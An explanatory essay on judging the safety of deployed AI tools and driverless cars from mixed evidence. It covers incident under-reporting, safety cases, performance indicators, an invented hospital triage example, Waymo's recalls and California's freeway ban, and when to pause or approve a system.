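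Another study from the project, by Dominic Furniss and colleagues (2020), used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how intensive care staff give drugs by infusion. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as prescribing the drug, preparing the syringe and checking the patient's identity. For each one, they ask clinicians what must happen before it, what it produces, and how its timing and accuracy vary on a busy day. They then trace how variation in one function affects the others.

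Suppose nurses say that in an emergency they start an infusion on a doctor's spoken order and the doctor enters the prescription afterwards, although the written procedure requires the prescription first. A pump that cannot start without a matching prescription would then delay treatment for the sickest patients. If staff could easily bypass the check, it would stop protecting patients when staff are most rushed. The hospital can test the nurses' account by comparing the times of prescriptions and infusions in its records. If 40 of the last 2,000 infusions began before their prescriptions, the designers need a safe way to handle about one infusion in 50.

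## Weighing mixed evidence in a safety decision

A hospital deciding whether to keep an AI tool may have a good validation study, a handful of worrying reports and long periods with no reports. A few well-investigated reports can prove that a failure happens, but an absence of reports proves very little unless people notice and report nearly every failure.

### What silence means

Suppose a hospital uses a tool 10,000 times, and the tool harms one patient per 1,000 uses. About 10 patients come to harm. If staff report 5% of such harms, the expected number of reports is:

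10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5

Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of no reports is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the hospital will probably receive none about a tool that has harmed 10 people. If staff reported 95% of harms, the expected number of reports would be 9.5 and the chance of receiving none only about 1 in 13,000. If they reported 14%, the share of harmful events that US hospital staff reported in the inspector general's 2012 study, the chance of receiving none would be 25%.

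How much an absence of reports should reassure people therefore depends heavily on how often staff report harm. Suppose a manager thinks the tool is equally likely to harm one patient in 1,000 or none at all. After 10,000 uses without a report, she should lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 38% if staff report 5% of harms, and to almost zero if they report 95%.

The zero-failure bound must also be corrected for under-reporting. If a share r of harms is reported and n uses produce no reports, the harm rate is at most about 3 ÷ (n × r) with 95% confidence. At 5% reporting, the limit after 10,000 uses without a report is 6 per 1,000, so the tool could have harmed up to 60 patients. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take 60,000 uses without a report, and a tool with exactly that rate would harm about 60 people over those uses.

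Even these figures are optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that each harm has an independent chance of reaching the database. In practice, a whole department may fail to recognise a type of error. If staff are equally likely to report 10% of harms or none, the average reporting rate is still 5%, but the probability that the database receives no reports rises from 61% to 68%.

Three confirmed reports show that the tool has harmed at least three patients, however poor the reporting system is. The reports must be confirmed because a log may show that the tool was offline when a nurse blamed it.

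### Safety cases and performance indicators

Engineers who write a safety case have to show how each piece of evidence bears on the decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and the argument is the reasoning for why those facts support the claim. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, counts earlier field experience as a source of evidence.

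A hospital might claim that its scan software delays no urgent patient by more than ten minutes, and cite 5,000 timed scans as evidence. It would have to explain why it expects next year's scans to resemble those 5,000, and critics could then challenge that specific explanation. If all the scans came from weekdays, they would be weak evidence about delays on a Sunday night with one radiologist on duty.

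UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case that covers a given use in a given environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as set out in the safety case, so the people who write the case also decide what counts as safe. A regulator has to judge that definition as well as the evidence that the product meets it.

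The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which connect claims to data from real use. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. A camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians is not an indicator by itself, because that rate could be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether other sensors detect the pedestrians the camera misses.

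When a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, engineers must treat the associated claim as false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. An indicator within its threshold therefore does not prove the claim, just as an absence of incident reports does not prove that a system is safe.

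Thresholds for rare events should allow for chance. Koopman and Kane give the example of a fleet with a budget of one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. If the fleet exactly meets this budget, it still has an 18% chance of at least one such incident in 20 million kilometres, so a single incident does not show that the fleet exceeds its budget. The chance of two or more is under 2%, so a second incident would be hard to dismiss as bad luck.

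Lagging indicators count losses such as crashes, while leading indicators give warning before a loss, for example by counting how often a backup system was needed. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for any crash that the leading indicators gave no warning of, because it would show that the company was measuring the wrong things.

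#### Floods in Atlanta

Field data can disprove an assumption that seemed reasonable in theory. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its driverless cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross on faster roads. All the affected cars had received an interim remedy.

Later that month, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. The Next Web reports that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on official alerts, so it had no signal to act on. One car stopped in water almost up to its headlights, and Waymo suspended service in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

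Relying on alerts in a safety case would have meant assuming that they are issued before the water arrives. A useful leading indicator would be the number of times any car detects standing water with no alert in force. Even shallow puddles would count, so engineers might have learned that the assumption was wrong before a car got stuck.

### When clinicians contradict a validation study

In an invented example, a tool sorts emergency patients into "urgent" and "routine". In a validation study on 40,000 past visits, it classed 96% of critically ill patients as urgent. In its safety case, the hospital claims that the tool will class at least 95% of such patients as urgent in everyday use.

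In the first three months, the hospital sees 10,000 patients, 500 of them critically ill. Nurses file three reports about critically ill patients whom the tool classed as routine. Three reports are consistent with the study, since a tool that catches 96% of 500 critically ill patients would miss 20.

The details of the reports are more informative. All three patients arrived by ambulance during a busy period, and nobody had entered their pulse, blood pressure or temperature when the tool scored them. If this is true of one critically ill patient in ten and has nothing to do with the misses, the chance of finding it in all three reports is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. That calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence if the nurses noticed the pattern first and then reported only the cases that fitted it. It is still a good reason to check every critically ill patient's record, which gives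 these results:

| Critically ill patients | Number | Classed as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs entered before scoring | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| Vital signs missing | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 452 (90%) |

The validation study's figure of 96% was correct for the records it used. Those records were complete because someone had filled in the vital signs by the end of the visit. In everyday use, the software replaced missing values with normal ones, which made very sick patients look well. The claim of 95% is therefore false for this hospital.

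The three reports covered only 6% of the 48 misses, but the nurses had identified where to look. A larger validation study on completed records would have estimated the 96% figure more precisely without revealing the fault.

The hospital can keep the tool but have the software withhold a score until the vital signs are in, and let nurses sort those patients themselves. If that works, reviewers should find about 20 misses over the next three months, down from 48, provided they again check every critically ill patient instead of waiting for reports. Managers should also ask the nurses how the change is going, because someone in a hurry might make up plausible vital signs to get a score.

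Some hospitals combine automatic monitoring with this kind of review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a monitoring service for imaging AI at multiple health facilities. When the service detects a drop in performance or a disagreement, clinical administrators can review the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring.

### Matching evidence to claims

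The triage tool's validation study and the nurses' reports supported different claims. The same is true of most disputes about mixed evidence:

| Evidence | Can the failure happen? | How often? | Safer than the alternative? | What causes it? | Did the fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Yes, if common | Yes, if common, at the trial's sites | Best evidence for common outcomes | Shows that use of the system causes harm, seldom how | Yes, if researchers compare versions at random |
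| Operating record with exposure | Yes, if someone detects it | Best evidence if detection is nearly complete | Only with a matched benchmark | Little by itself | Yes, if it includes software versions |
| Observational comparison | Yes, for recorded outcomes | Yes, for recorded outcomes | Moderate to weak, depending on confounding | Clues | Sometimes, if nothing else changed |
| Incident reports | Yes, once confirmed | No, only a minimum | No | Clues | A repeat can show that it failed; silence shows little |
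| Investigation with logs and replay | Best evidence | No | No | Best evidence | Shows that the known case no longer fails |
| Practitioner knowledge | Yes, for what people see directly | Roughly, for frequent events | No | Good leads, especially on how people use the system | Early warning of repeats and workarounds |

More evidence of one kind cannot answer a question that kind of evidence does not address. Even a thousand confirmed incident reports would not show that a triage tool was worse than nurses working alone. Showing that requires a comparison with nurses, but even a perfect comparison would not reveal that missing vital signs caused the tool's errors.

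### Pausing and approving

A regulator may reasonably pause a system on evidence that would be far too weak to approve one. The two standards can even follow from a single rule. Let p be the probability that the triage tool has a serious fault. Suppose that over a month a faulty tool would cause H more deaths than the old method of sorting patients, while a sound one would prevent B deaths. Pausing saves more lives than it costs, on average, when:

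p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 18 and B is 2, the threshold is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. A hospital that follows this rule will pause the tool if it thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 10%, and will approve it only if it is more than 90% confident that there is none. People who object that three reports "don't prove" a fault are asking for more certainty than the decision to pause requires.

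Practical differences can move the threshold. A short pause gives investigators time to learn more, which favours pausing early. A tool may be harder to withdraw after years of use, because staff have lost practice in the old method or the hospital has cut the posts it required. An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot carrying a load or keeping its balance.

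#### The cost of a false alarm

Pausing a system that is safer than its alternative also hurts people, although nobody can identify the victims. Waymo's crash figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, replacing the fleet with human drivers for four weeks in October 2025, about eight million miles of driving, would have led to about 25 more injury crashes.

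Frequent checks produce more false alarms than managers may expect. If a hospital tests a tool that works properly every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. With 50 such tools, it should expect about 30 a year. Analysts can use statistical methods that allow for repeated checks. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals need methods that are this rigorous and also require few confirmed diagnoses.

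A narrow pause does much less harm if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose the triage hospital withdraws the tool only for patients without recorded vital signs, who account for a tenth of its benefit and all of the suspected danger. B falls to 0.2 and H stays at 18, so the threshold drops from 10% to about 1%. Three unconfirmed reports could be enough to meet it. The hospital can also gather evidence during the pause by letting the tool score these patients without showing staff the scores.

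#### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car hit anything.

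The DMV could justify the ban without an injury or a crash rate. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June over the same kind of failure (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), and new incursions showed that the repair had not eliminated the hazard, although it may have made incursions rarer. The number of extra injuries the ban might cause is also unclear, because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. A taxi that avoids the freeway may still carry its passenger on ordinary streets, where crashes are more common per mile.

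*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service in California. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the state's ban lasts until the company corrects the problems, so Waymo now has to prove that it has. If its cars had entered one in every 1,000 closures they encountered, for example, they would need to pass about 3,000 without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo could collect some of that evidence on closed courses or with a safety driver at the wheel.

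California also requires companies seeking approval to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles at each phase and submit a structured safety case, under rules adopted in 2026 (California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That mileage can reveal gross defects but provides little evidence about injury risk. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case.

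The rules also allow temporary restrictions much narrower than a freeway ban. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area for the duration of an incident, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A fire commander can keep the cars off one street without proving anything about the fleet, and a needless order means a detour for a few passengers.

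### Three positions on deployment

#### Trials before wide use

The doctors Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu argue in *Ending Medical Reversal* (2015) that medicine should test treatments properly before they spread. With colleagues, they had reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better, or was worse, than a simpler or older alternative. Researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt, so the share for all of medicine could be lower.

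Their best argument is that the longer hospitals wait to run a trial, the harder it becomes. Once hospitals have bought a tool and rebuilt their routines around it, few will agree to switch it off at random, so they lose the chance of a fair comparison. Only three of 1,357 AI devices have had trials of patient outcomes, which suggests that hospitals may be losing that chance repeatedly.

Some critics apply the same reasoning to cars. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes one who points out that a drug company cannot avoid the rules on trials by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway. Pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Schneier finds both this argument and the opposing one compelling.

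Requiring trials cannot settle the question of rare deaths, however, and if the system works, a delay means that people die whom it could have saved. Hospitals can reduce the delay by randomising the order in which they adopt a tool. If a maker can install it in only two hospitals a month, drawing lots for the next two provides a comparison group without making patients wait longer than they otherwise would.

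#### Approval followed by close monitoring

Supporters of earlier approval point to the patients and passengers who would benefit in the meantime. In The New York Times in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to those of a trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, urges regulators to advance safety rather than seek perfection.

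The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers among others, wants the evidence required for a medical device to rise with the product's risk, and to take account of safeguards and controls after sale. It was responding to a discussion paper on generative AI devices that the FDA published in August 2026. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also points out, fairly, that a program can cause harm by sending too many healthy people to hospital as well as by telling sick people to stay at home.

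The best argument for approving a product early and monitoring it in use is that some harms appear only after millions of uses, so even a strict approval process will miss them. But this works only if the monitoring happens. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe current monitoring as often manual and sporadic. A regulator who lowers the standard for approval in return for monitoring should therefore require, before the first sale, named measurements, a count of uses and thresholds for a pause.

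#### Engineering safety cases

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that a good average does not excuse an avoidable danger. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, he called the incidents a collapse of the company's safety argument, because its engineers had twice failed to repair a fault they knew about. A human driver with dozens of violations could not avoid punishment by pointing out that he had not yet hit a child.

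Koopman wanted Waymo to keep school buses that were loading or unloading outside its operational design domain until it could handle them, for example by avoiding bus stops at the scheduled times. He does not ask for perfection in every road situation. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* likewise treats lower average harm as a starting point and urges companies to address the situations where risk is concentrated.

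The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that developers of the most capable AI models tend to write safety cases to justify a finished model, whereas in other industries the work is also meant to influence the design.

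Independent reviewers can reduce this bias if they have access to the data and look for reasons the claims might be false. The reviewers should include firefighters, nurses and bus drivers, because they are likely to know which assumptions fail in practice.

Koopman's standard and the argument from averages conflict less than their defenders suggest when a company can separate the dangerous situation from the rest of its service. Waymo could keep most of its safety benefit while avoiding school buses or freeway construction. A hospital could do the same by withholding scores for patients with no recorded vital signs. The conflict is much harder to avoid if a fault could appear anywhere, such as an occasional failure to see a child in dark clothing. A regulator would then have to choose between tolerating a danger that a careful driver would avoid and accepting more injuries overall.
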